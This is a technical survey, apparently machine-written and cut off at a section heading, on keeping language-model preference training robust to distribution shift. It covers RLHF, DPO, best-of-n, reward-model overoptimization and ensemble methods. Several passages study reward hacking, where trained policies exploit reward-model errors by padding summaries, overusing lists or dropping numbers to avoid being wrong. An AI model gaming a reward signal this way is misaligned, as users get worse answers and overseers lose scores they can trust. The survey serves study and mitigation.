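# Methods for keeping LLM preference alignment robust to distribution shift, and how they compare

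## How preference training works and where distribution shift enters

Developers use preference training to steer a language model towards answers that people, or AI models standing in for people, judge to be better. It comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large corpus. A pretrained model on its own makes a poor assistant. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), Llama 3.1 405B Base completes the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with the right name, then continues into unrelated web text about gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which has had preference training and other fine-tuning, gives the name and the dates of the two terms, then stops.

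Preference training data consist of judgments that particular people made, at a particular time, about particular answers to particular prompts. In use, the model receives different prompts, writes different answers and serves different people. A distribution shift is any difference between a model's training data and the data it handles later, in testing or in use. A model can fit its training data closely and still perform poorly after a shift. The methods that researchers have proposed to address this problem all change some part of one standard procedure.

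### From preference pairs to a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from a model that developers have already fine-tuned on example answers so that it follows instructions. This model is a policy, meaning a probability distribution over answers $y$ to a prompt $x$. Developers sample two answers to the same prompt and record which one an annotator prefers. The prompt, the two answers and this label form a preference pair.

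Turning choices into scores takes an assumption about how people choose. Most methods use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every answer a hidden numerical quality, its reward $r(x,y)$, and sets the probability that an annotator prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ at

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

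Annotators are predicted to split evenly between two answers with equal rewards, to prefer an answer with a one-point lead 73 percent of the time, and to prefer one with a three-point lead 95 percent of the time. These predictions depend only on the difference in reward, so adding ten points to the reward of every answer to one prompt would not change them.

A reward model is a model that gives an answer such a score. Usually it is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. Developers train it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising, on average over the preference pairs,

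$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

The loss on a pair is 0.13 if the reward model scores the preferred answer two points above the other, and 2.13 if it scores it two points below. According to Lambert, training usually stops after one pass through the data because further passes risk overfitting. The loss is computed only on the answers in the dataset, which in the standard procedure are answers the starting policy was likely to write.

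### Training the policy, or selecting without training

Developers next adjust the policy $\pi$ to earn high scores while a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, holds it back. The quantity to maximise is the average reward of the policy's answers minus $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies. The KL divergence is the average, over answers that the current policy writes, of

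$$\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The KL penalty is zero when the policies agree and grows large when the new policy favours answers that the reference policy would almost never give. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give two reasons for using it: it keeps the policy near the answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. The standard procedure therefore already contains a defence against distribution shift. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still included the penalty in 2026.

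Text is made of discrete pieces, so ordinary gradient methods cannot trace the score back through the written answer. Developers use reinforcement learning instead, and for years the usual algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO). In each round, the current policy writes a batch of answers and the reward model scores them. The program subtracts the KL penalty from each score and compares the result with an estimate of the policy's usual result on that prompt. It then makes answers above the estimate more probable and the rest less probable, while limiting how far the policy can move in one round. The updated policy writes the answers for the next round, and from then on the reward model is scoring text that no annotator has compared.

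Best-of-n selection skips training the policy. The reference policy writes $n$ answers, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. This takes extra computation for every reply. Like training, selection produces a new policy, and researchers usually give its KL divergence from the reference policy as $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 1.8 for 16 answers and 5.9 for 1,000. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula is only an upper bound. In its counterexample, a model has two equally likely answers, one better than the other. The divergence can never exceed $\log 2$, or about 0.69, because selection can at most return the better answer every time, while the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases. The formula is close to correct for long answers, where the same text rarely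 appears twice among the $n$ attempts.

### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues derived it from the KL-penalised objective above, which has a known exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

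The best policy takes the reference policy's probabilities and scales each one up or down according to the reward. $Z(x)$ is the sum that makes the probabilities add to one, and nobody can compute it, because it runs over every possible answer. The derivation uses the log-ratio of an answer, $\ell(y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, which measures how far a policy has raised that answer relative to the reference policy. Taking logarithms of the solution and solving for the reward gives

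$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\ell^*(y) + \beta \log Z(x),$$

where $\ell^*$ is the log-ratio of the best policy.

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. Putting the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$ turns the reward-model loss into the DPO loss, $-\log \sigma(m)$, where

$$m = \beta\,\big(\ell_\theta(y_w) - \ell_\theta(y_l)\big)$$

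and $\ell_\theta$ is the log-ratio of the policy in training.

The margin $m$ is the scaled difference between how much the policy has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer and how much it has raised that of the rejected answer, both relative to the reference policy.

This example uses one pair and $\beta = 0.1$. The reference policy gives the preferred answer a log-probability of −42 and the other answer −40. These values are low because whole answers are always very improbable. The table compares this starting point with two policies that training might reach.

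| | Preferred answer | Other answer | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | −42 | −40 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Policy A | −40 | −43 | 0.5 | 0.474 |
| Policy B | −45 | −50 | 0.7 | 0.403 |

For policy A, the two log-ratios are +2 and −3, so their difference is 5 and the margin is a tenth of that, 0.5. Policy B has the lower loss even though its preferred answer has become about twenty times less likely than at the start, because the other answer's probability has fallen further. The lost probability has gone to answers outside the pair, which the label doesn't cover. Lambert calls this pattern preference displacement and notes that its exact effect in practice is not well known. A policy can therefore drift into unfamiliar text even when its training data never change.

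### The kinds of shift

A preference pair is created when a user from some group writes a prompt, a policy writes two answers, and a person chooses between them. Any part of this process can change while the rest stays the same.

The clearest case of distribution shift is a change in prompts. Suppose a developer trains a model on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, and a hospital then uses it to summarise discharge letters. People may want the same things from a summary in both settings. But no summary in the training pairs was rejected for leaving out a drug dose, so the reward model had no chance to learn how much that omission matters.

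Preferences can also change while the prompts and answers stay the same. Users who once liked long replies with headings may grow tired of them and reverse their choice between the same two answers. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) simulates this drift with synthetic data that has 100 time steps, 20 comparisons per step, and hidden preference weights that switch to new values at step 67. The early labels in such a dataset were correct when annotators gave them, but a method that weights all pairs equally will keep learning from them after preferences have changed.

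A change in the mix of user groups can reverse the average preference even if no individual changes their mind. Suppose experienced programmers prefer bare code to code with an explanation 80 percent of the time, and beginners only 10 percent of the time. If experienced programmers supply 80 percent of the training pairs and beginners the rest, bare code wins 66 percent of all comparisons, and a reward model that has no information about the user will rank it higher. If beginners then become 70 percent of the users, bare code would win only 31 percent.

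In these three cases the change comes from outside training, but new answers come from training itself, which is meant to make the policy write differently from the model that supplied the pairs. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, illustrate the danger with length. If longer answers are always better within the training data, the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher without limit. Training then rewards the policy for moving to lengths at which longer answers are no longer better. This requires no change in user behaviour, so a developer who tests on the training prompts will still encounter it.

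*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) showed that collecting more pairs from the starting policy does not necessarily help. The argument assumes that no reward model of the chosen size can match human judgment exactly, so training finds the parameters with the smallest average loss over the starting policy's answers. After the first update, the policy's answers come from a different distribution, for which other parameters would generally be better. Even unlimited pairs from the starting policy would not bring the reward model closer to those parameters. The argument does not apply to a reward model that is right about every answer. Practical reward models are surely imperfect, but it takes experiments to determine how much this matters. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) offers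 some indirect evidence: PPO made faster progress on the true reward when the reward model kept adapting to the current policy's answers.

Some theories of distribution shift do not cover changes in the answer pairs. *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026), for instance, allows for changes in groups, prompts and preferences but holds the answer pairs fixed, because the offline dataset determines them.

Wrong labels in the training data are a separate problem from distribution shift. If an annotator prefers answer A but clicks on B, the label is false even if the prompts, answers and people stay the same after training. Distribution shift can occur even when every label is correct. If one click in five goes to the wrong answer at random, a preference shared by 90 percent of annotators appears in the data as 74 percent. The reward model still ranks the answers correctly but underestimates the gap between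 them. To correct for this, a developer needs an estimate of the error rate but doesn't need to know anything about future users. Some methods still treat wrong labels as a form of changed preference, because both change the label but not the pair of answers being compared.

A minority choice is also not an error, because the Bradley-Terry model predicts that the lower-reward answer will sometimes win, and will win often when the two rewards are close. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) drew 300,000 labels from that model, and 33.6 percent of them favored the lower-reward answer.

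### Overoptimization

When a policy is trained to maximize the score of an imperfect reward model, its answers improve for a while and then get worse, even as the score keeps rising. Overoptimization is the point at which a higher score starts to mean a worse answer. It differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy earns higher scores on new prompts too, but those scores no longer reflect what people want.

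Researchers had often seen this before 2022, but measuring it was expensive because each point on a curve needed a fresh round of human judgments. Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, replaced the humans with a stronger reward model of 6 billion parameters, called the gold reward model, and treated its scores as true human judgment. They used it to score 100,000 pairs of answers and marked the higher-scoring answer in every pair as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized policies against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model. The gold model only approximates what people want, but it can score thousands of results without new human judgments.

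Two simple curves fitted the results. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold reward followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants, different for each method, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the coefficient of the KL penalty. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. Under the best-of-n formula, the gold reward peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. Under the reinforcement learning formula, it returns to its starting level later, at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results when they later ran the experiment up to $n = 60{,}000$.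 The reinforcement learning curve cannot be right very close to $d = 0$, where its slope becomes infinite.

Larger reward models had smaller $\beta$ and higher peaks. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000; with fewer, the reward models did little better than chance. Larger policies were no more prone to overoptimization than smaller ones. Policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, although the larger one started from a higher level and had less to gain.

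Gao and colleagues attribute the downward bend mostly to answers falling outside the reward model's training distribution. This is plausible given the curves, but the experiment did not vary this shift separately from the reward model's other faults.

Raising the KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold reward at any given KL divergence. Its effect resembled stopping the training early, which keeps the policy out of the region where the reward model is inaccurate but does not make the reward model more accurate there. This finding might depend heavily on the training settings. Reinforcement learning also required far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a comparable amount of optimization, so a distance that is safe for one method cannot be assumed safe for the other.

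DPO is also prone to overoptimization, even though it has no separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters with DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They found the same rise and fall in how often a GPT-4 judge preferred the models' summaries. With a weak KL constraint, the best results often came after only a quarter of one pass through the data. They attribute the decline to the freedom seen in policy B above: a finite set of preference pairs leaves many policies with equally low loss, and some of these put much of their probability on answers the data never covered.

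More data pushes the peak outwards, but slowly. Aouad and colleagues repeated the gold-reward design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, smaller reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They also proved a ceiling for a simplified setting in which the rewards of different answers are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation $s$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the gain over the starting policy cannot exceed

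$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Beyond the point where $K$ equals the logarithm, moving further from the reference policy cannot raise the ceiling, and it risks overoptimization. In the experiments with the smallest reward model, the peak gain followed the square root of $\log M$ closely ($R^2 = 0.992$). Plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well, at 0.990, so the exact form remains open, but growth in proportion to $M$ fitted badly, at 0.571. Taken at face value, the square-root law means that going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the peak by about 40 percent. The tests used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers that approximates reinforcement learning; a trained policy could behave differently.

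Collecting new labels on the policy's new answers addresses the shift more directly. Gao and colleagues used their fitted curve to estimate the benefit of dividing a training run into $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each. If the constants stay the same across stages and the distances add up, the final gold reward rises by $\beta d \log k$. The gain is largest for the policies that move furthest, which are also the most exposed to answer shift. But every stage needs another round of annotation, and Ackermann and colleagues cite that cost and delay as their reason for seeking corrections that use existing labels.

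## Reward-model ensembles

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and combines their scores into one. It requires more training on the existing labels, but no new ones. Many different parameter settings fit a finite set of preference pairs about equally well. Models with these settings give similar scores to answers like those in the data, but their scores can differ on other kinds of answers. If a policy drifts towards strange answers that one reward model overrates, the other models may score those answers lower. The spread between the scores then serves as a warning, which a single reward model cannot provide.

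### Three ways to combine scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for combining the scores $R_1,\dots,R_k$ of $k$ reward models. Mean optimization uses the average. Worst-case optimization uses the lowest score. Uncertainty-weighted optimization starts from the average and subtracts a multiple $\lambda$ of the variance between the models:

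$$R_{\text{UWO}} = \bar R - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(R_i - \bar R\big)^2 .$$

The last two rules are forms of pessimism, since both lower an answer's score when the models disagree about it. In the example below, five reward models score three answers to one prompt, with $\lambda = 0.5$. Answer A is actually the best.

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
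|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| B | 3.0, 0.8, 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 | 1.20 | 0.6 | 0.79 |
| C | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.00 | 1.9 | 2.00 |

One model overrates answer B so much that B ranks above A under the mean, but not under the two pessimistic rules. All five models overrate answer C by a similar amount, and C ranks first under every rule.

The minimum and the variance are meaningful only if the models score on a common scale, which ordinary training does not ensure. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on differences in reward, so each model can add its own constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt. If one model's scores for a prompt are ten points below the others', that model always supplies the minimum and the others have no influence. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) fixes this by adding a small multiple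 of $(r(x,y_w)+r(x,y_l))^2$ to the loss. Scores of 7 and 5 have the same Bradley-Terry loss as scores of 1 and −1, but the squared sum is 144 for the first pair and zero for the second, so training favours scores centred near zero. The mean does not need this correction, because adding a constant to every answer's score does not change how the answers rank.

### Tests against a gold reward model

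Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' gold-reward experiment with openly available models, using a policy with 1.4 billion parameters and a gold reward model with 7 billion. The starting policy wrote two answers to each of 46,000 instructions, and the gold model's scores determined which answer was labeled preferred. They also made a second version of the dataset with 25 percent of the labels flipped, because human annotators often disagree.

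Most of the experiments used ensembles of five reward models, each with 44 million parameters. All five started from the same pretrained model and trained on the same pairs. They differed only in their random seed, which set the initial values of the scoring layer and the order of the data.

The best-of-n experiments used up to 12,500 answers per prompt. All three rules improved final gold reward over the average single reward model, by about 30 percent with clean labels and about 75 percent with noisy ones. Worst-case and uncertainty-weighted optimization showed no overoptimization in either setting, but mean optimization did when the labels were noisy.

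Percentages of a reward are hard to interpret because they depend on where the scale has its zero. Coste and colleagues also counted how often the gold model scored an ensemble's answer above a single model's answer to the same prompt. In best-of-n selection with 44-million-parameter reward models and noisy labels, the ensemble won 58.2 percent of these comparisons with the variance penalty and 57.8 percent with the plain mean. With 1.3-billion-parameter reward models, the figures were 73.8 and 72.3 percent. Most of the final gain in best-of-n therefore came from using five models, and the variance penalty added little.

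Pessimism mattered more in reinforcement learning. After PPO against the 1.3-billion-parameter reward models, the policy trained with the variance penalty won 63.1 percent of its comparisons with policies trained on a single reward model, while the policy trained on the ensemble's mean reward won 56.2 percent. But neither pessimistic rule fully prevented overoptimization in PPO on its own. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 did prevent it, without noticeably reducing gold reward. With a single reward model, the researchers needed a coefficient of 0.2 to prevent overoptimization, and the final gold reward was much lower.

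PPO probably still needed the small KL penalty because it can move further from the starting policy than best-of-n can. Taking the minimum of five scores protects the policy only when at least one model does not overrate the answer. Best-of-n can only choose among answers the starting policy wrote, but PPO can eventually produce answers that all five models overrate, like answer C in the table. The KL penalty still works on those answers because it does not depend on the reward models.

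Coste and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, but their measurements of disagreement are consistent with it. With noisy labels, the variance between the five models grew about 2.5-fold during PPO on the mean score, but only about 20 percent with a variance penalty. PPO on the mean had moved the policy towards answers on which the models disagreed. The variance penalty mostly prevented this, so the errors the policy could still exploit were largely ones the models shared.

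Ensembles of four reward models did noticeably better than ensembles of three, a fifth member added little, and most reasonable values of $\lambda$ worked. With the small KL penalty, the ensembles remained stable when the researchers extended PPO from 3,000 to 10,000 steps. A reward model's loss on held-out pairs did not predict how well it would withstand optimization. The member with the highest loss did not lead to overoptimization, but some members with lower losses did. A developer therefore cannot replace the ensemble with the member that has the lowest validation loss.

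### Where useful disagreement comes from

An ensemble's disagreement is useful only if it is larger where the models are wrong. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, found that this relation can be weak. They fine-tuned several copies of one pretrained language model, giving each a new final layer and a random half of the preference pairs. For one test, they took the labels from another reward model whose exact preference probabilities they knew, so they could measure each ensemble's true error on every pair. The rank correlation between disagreement and error never exceeded 0.36, where 1 would mean that disagreement ranked the pairs exactly by error. They also used disagreement to choose which pairs of summaries to label next. After 4,096 labels, the resulting model was no more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen pairs.

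Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this by pretraining five T5 language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. Models of the same size differed only in the random seed, which set their initial parameters and their sample of the pretraining text. For each task, the researchers then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times with different seeds, producing 25 reward models per size. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, answering helpfully in a dialogue, and summarizing news articles without factual errors.

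The 25 models were about equally accurate on held-out data from the training distribution. At the largest size, their accuracy on Reddit summaries averaged 71.4 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But they often disagreed about which of many answers was best. Given 16 summaries of the same post, two reward models with the same pretraining chose the same winner 57 percent of the time, and two with different pretraining did so only 40 percent of the time.

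The researchers then compared five-model ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds with ensembles whose members shared their pretraining and differed only in the fine-tuning seed. The table shows results for the mean rule on Reddit summaries. A larger, separately pretrained T5 reward model graded the summaries. Win rates are against the starting policy, and the last three rows use the weakest KL penalty tested.

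| | Single model | Same pretraining | Different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, best of 64, 3B reward models | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Reward after PPO, 3B reward models | 1.73 | 2.36 | 2.37 |
| Reward after PPO, 770M reward models | 1.43 | 1.56 | 2.04 |
| Reward after PPO, 220M reward models | −1.78 | −1.31 | −0.82 |

Both kinds of ensemble beat a single model throughout. Using reward models with different pretraining helped most in PPO at the two smaller sizes, but made almost no difference in PPO at 3 billion parameters. With the smallest reward models, the policy overoptimized even against the ensemble with different pretraining, since tripling the KL coefficient raised the final reward from −0.82 to −0.34.

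How the members' scores were combined mattered less than which models were in the ensemble. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and the minimum was generally the worst. The pessimistic rules did slightly better only with smaller reward models on Reddit summaries, where individual members may have made large errors more often. This could partly explain why pessimism helped in the experiments of Coste and colleagues, most of which used much smaller reward models.

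Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for errors shared by every member of ensembles whose members had different pretraining. In the dialogue task, lists made up about 8 percent of both preferred and rejected answers in the preference data. After PPO, about half of the answers were lists, whether the reward came from the ensemble or from any one of three of its five members. Reddit summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest stretch of text they shared with the original post. Preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than rejected ones and only slightly more likely to copy, but training amplified both tendencies far beyond anything in the data. When models were trained for factual accuracy, their news summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a summary with fewer specific statements has fewer chances to be wrong.

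Ensembles tend to measure uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected answers but underestimate it far from the training data. If every model has learned that slightly longer summaries are slightly better, every model may extend that trend to summaries of twice the usual length. Their scores then agree, so the estimated uncertainty is low even if the scores are wrong.

One possible reason the two studies reach different conclusions is that they define a good answer differently. In the gold-reward experiment, the gold model's score is correct by definition, so if the gold model and the small reward models all overrate long answers, the experiment records no error. Eisenstein and colleagues trained on human preferences and inspected the resulting text for changes that no score would reveal. They also used PaLM 2, a general-purpose language model that had not seen the preference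 data, as a second judge. Ensembles still had an advantage under PaLM 2's ratings, but there was more overoptimization than under those of the T5 grader, which had trained on the same preferences as the reward models.

### Cheaper ensembles

Five separate reward models take five times as much training and memory as one, and all five must be loaded while PPO runs, alongside the policy and the reference policy. Most less demanding designs share the body of the network, which turns text into a list of numbers, and keep separate only the parts that turn those numbers into a score.

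A multi-head ensemble has one body and several scoring layers, called heads. A LoRA ensemble also lets each member adjust the body. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves a weight matrix $W$ unchanged and adds the product $BA$ of two much thinner matrices, so only $A$ and $B$ need training. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, $A$ and $B$ together have 65,536 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix.

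*Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the parameter counts, where $M$ is the number of parameters in the body, $L$ the number in a head and $A$ the number in an adapter. The last column assumes that each adapter is 1 percent of the size of the body.

| Design | Parameters for $k$ members | Three members, 7-billion-parameter body |
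|---|---|---|
| Separate models | $k(M+L)$ | about 21 billion |
| Multi-head | $M+kL$ | about 7 billion |
| LoRA | $M+kL+kA$ | about 7.2 billion |

The LoRA design saves less computing time than memory. Each adapter changes the shared model's internal computations, so the text has to pass through the model once per ensemble member. A multi-head ensemble needs only one pass.

Zhang and colleagues tested ensembles of three reward models built on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, with GPT-4 as the judge. In best-of-n selection, the ensembles of separate models and of LoRA adapters did best. In PPO, the separate models needed too much memory to run, and the LoRA ensemble again did best. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, the LoRA ensemble averaged 4.35 and the multi-head ensemble 4.20, with error ranges of 0.12 and 0.10, so the difference is uncertain. LoRA alone was not enough to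 turn a general language model into a good reward model, so the researchers first had to fine-tune the whole model body on part of the preference data and then train the adapters on the rest. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the ensemble's mean reward made little difference.

Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, found that even the multi-head design can be sufficient. They used PPO to train a policy against the minimum of three heads on a 1.3-billion-parameter body. Its reward under a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model was similar to that of a policy trained with three separate reward models. The multi-head model needed only one pass through the preference data, whereas the separate models needed three to prevent overoptimization.

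Sharing a body carries the risk that Gleave and Irving identified. In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that ordinary LoRA ensembles estimated uncertainty poorly, and they suspected that the members were too alike. To make the members differ, they stack the members' $A$ matrices during training and increase the nuclear norm of the stack, which is the sum of its singular values, relative to its overall size. With two members of one row each and rows of length 1, the ratio is 1 if the rows are identical and about 1.41 if they are perpendicular. Policy training then subtracts a multiple of the members' standard deviation from the reward and keeps a separate KL penalty. In tests on Reddit summaries and helpful dialogue, they found that the uncertainty term was important for limiting overoptimization.

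Other methods get several scores, or a range of plausible scores, from one network. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared multi-head and LoRA ensembles with two such methods: dropout, which repeats the scoring with random parts of the network switched off, and a Bayesian head, which keeps a probability distribution over the final layer's weights. Its metric rewarded confident correct predictions on a standard benchmark of answer pairs and penalized confident wrong ones. No method was consistently best, and the network's size and starting weights mattered most. Methods that trained only heads on a frozen network did much better if that network had already been trained as a reward model. With a general-purpose network, they did worse than LoRA and dropout, which also adjust the network during training and so depend less on its starting weights. Most earlier work started from general-purpose models, which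 may explain some of its disappointing uncertainty estimates. *RewardUQ* did not train any policies, so it does not show whether better uncertainty estimates lead to better policies.

Averaging the members' weights, instead of their scores, brings the running cost down to that of one model but leaves no disagreement to measure.

### How shared errors limit an ensemble

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, worked out how much an ensemble can gain when its members make similar errors. Take one prompt and $J$ reward models with scores on a common scale. Model $j$ gives an answer the score $q + e_j$, where $q$ is the answer's true quality and $e_j$ is the model's error. Suppose that every model's error averages zero over the possible answers and has variance $\sigma^2$, and that the average correlation between two models' errors is $\rho$. The error of the mean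 score, $\bar e$, combines $J$ variances and $J(J-1)$ covariances:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{1}{J^2}\Big(J\sigma^2 + J(J-1)\rho\,\sigma^2\Big) = \frac{\sigma^2}{J_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}.$$

The effective size $J_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of independent reward models whose mean would be as accurate as the ensemble's. It equals $J$ if the errors are uncorrelated and 1 if they are identical. Four models whose errors have a correlation of $\rho = 0.65$ have an effective size of $4/2.95$, or about 1.4. Adding more models of the same kind hardly helps, because the effective size cannot exceed $1/\rho$, which is about 1.5 here.

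Optimization makes the remaining error worse, because it favours answers that the ensemble overrates. Suppose that the policy writes $K$ answers and the one with the highest mean score wins. Suppose also that the mean's errors have tails no heavier than those of a bell curve with variance $v = \sigma^2/J_{\text{eff}}$. In symbols, the average of $e^{t\bar e}$ is at most $e^{t^2v/2}$ for every $t$. The largest of $K$ numbers is never more than the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials, and applying this to $t$ times the errors gives, for any positive $t$,

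$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_k \bar e_k\big] \le \frac{\log K}{t} + \frac{t\,v}{2}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $t=\sqrt{2\log K / v}$, where it equals $\sqrt{2v\log K}$. The winning answer's error is at most the largest error, so on average its score overstates its quality by at most $\sqrt{2v\log K}$. Its quality falls short of the best available answer's by at most twice that on average.

The bound grows slowly with $K$. It is the same for selecting from $K$ answers with one reward model as for selecting from $K^{J_{\text{eff}}}$ answers with an ensemble of effective size $J_{\text{eff}}$. For $K=32$, four independent reward models could select from about a million answers before their bound exceeded the single model's bound for 32. With a correlation of 0.65, four models could select from only about 110.

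This is an upper bound on the average error, so the actual average may be lower. It applies to an adaptive search only if the errors still average zero given everything the search has found so far. PPO can easily break that condition by moving the policy towards answers that all the models overrate.

Disagreement cannot show how large the shared error is. Under the same assumptions, the average variance between the models' scores for an answer is

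$$\sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}\,(1-\rho),$$

which together with the variance of the mean's error adds up to exactly $\sigma^2$. Each model's error therefore divides into a part that shows up as disagreement and a part that survives averaging. With four models, $\sigma^2=1$ and $\rho=0.65$, the disagreement is 0.26 and the mean's error has variance 0.74. Four models with $\sigma^2=0.35$ and uncorrelated errors would show the same disagreement, but the variance of their mean's error would be only 0.09. A developer who sees only the scores could not tell these two ensembles apart from the amount of disagreement.

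Afrin and Shihab proved that no other calculation on the scores would reveal the models' shared error either. Suppose we add any function $h$ of the answers that averages zero to the true quality of every answer, and subtract it from every model's error. Each score is the sum of true quality and error, so the scores and any statistic computed from them stay the same, even though the shared error has changed.

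Suppose three reward models score an answer in list form 2.1, 2.0 and 1.9, and a plain answer 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9. The list may deserve a 2 and the plain answer a 1, with small errors in the scores. Or the list may deserve a 1 and the plain answer a 2, with all three models overrating the list by about one point and underrating the plain answer by the same amount. The scores fit both explanations equally well, so to decide between them a developer needs either outside evidence, such as new human judgments or a check of the answer against known facts, or further assumptions about the errors.

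This result explains why a variance penalty could not have prevented the long summaries and excess lists. The penalty acts on errors that differ between models, which averaging already reduces. It can still help when those errors are large, as they probably were in Coste and colleagues' noisy-label experiments.

### Measuring the effective size

Afrin and Shihab also measured the effective size of real ensembles. A set of four reward models, two from the DeBERTa family plus one Gemma and one Mistral model, had an effective size of 1.56 on answers from one small language model and 1.49 on answers from another. Both figures may be too low, because the researchers used a separate reward model as the standard of quality, and any independent error in that standard looks like an error shared by all four members. Learned standards from different model families did not agree with each other.

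A second test avoided this problem by using grade-school mathematics questions, whose final answers a program can check. A language model with 360 million parameters wrote 32 answers to each question. The researchers formed all 31 possible ensembles from five reward models and compared them on 120 test questions. Compared with the average single model, the ensemble of all five selected a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often (95 percent interval, 0.3 to 5.8). It more clearly reduced how much the scores overstated the selected answer's quality.

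The experiment then compared six ways of using the five models on the same answers, including taking the minimum score, penalising disagreement, and choosing weights to minimise the variance of the combined error. None was reliably better than the plain mean at selecting correct answers. The mean picked a correct answer for 10 percent of the questions and the best rules for 10.8 percent, a difference well within the margin of error. A perfect selector would have reached about 37 percent.

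These numbers come from one task and one answer-writing model, which solved only 3 percent of the questions when given a single attempt at each. Correct answers were so rare that the test could easily have missed a moderate difference between the rules.

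## Training a single reward model to hold up under shift

An ensemble cannot correct an error that all its members share, so researchers have also tried to make the individual reward model less error-prone by changing its weights, loss, training pairs or final layer. These methods do not change policy training, which still uses one reward model rather than several.

### How much accuracy reward models lose

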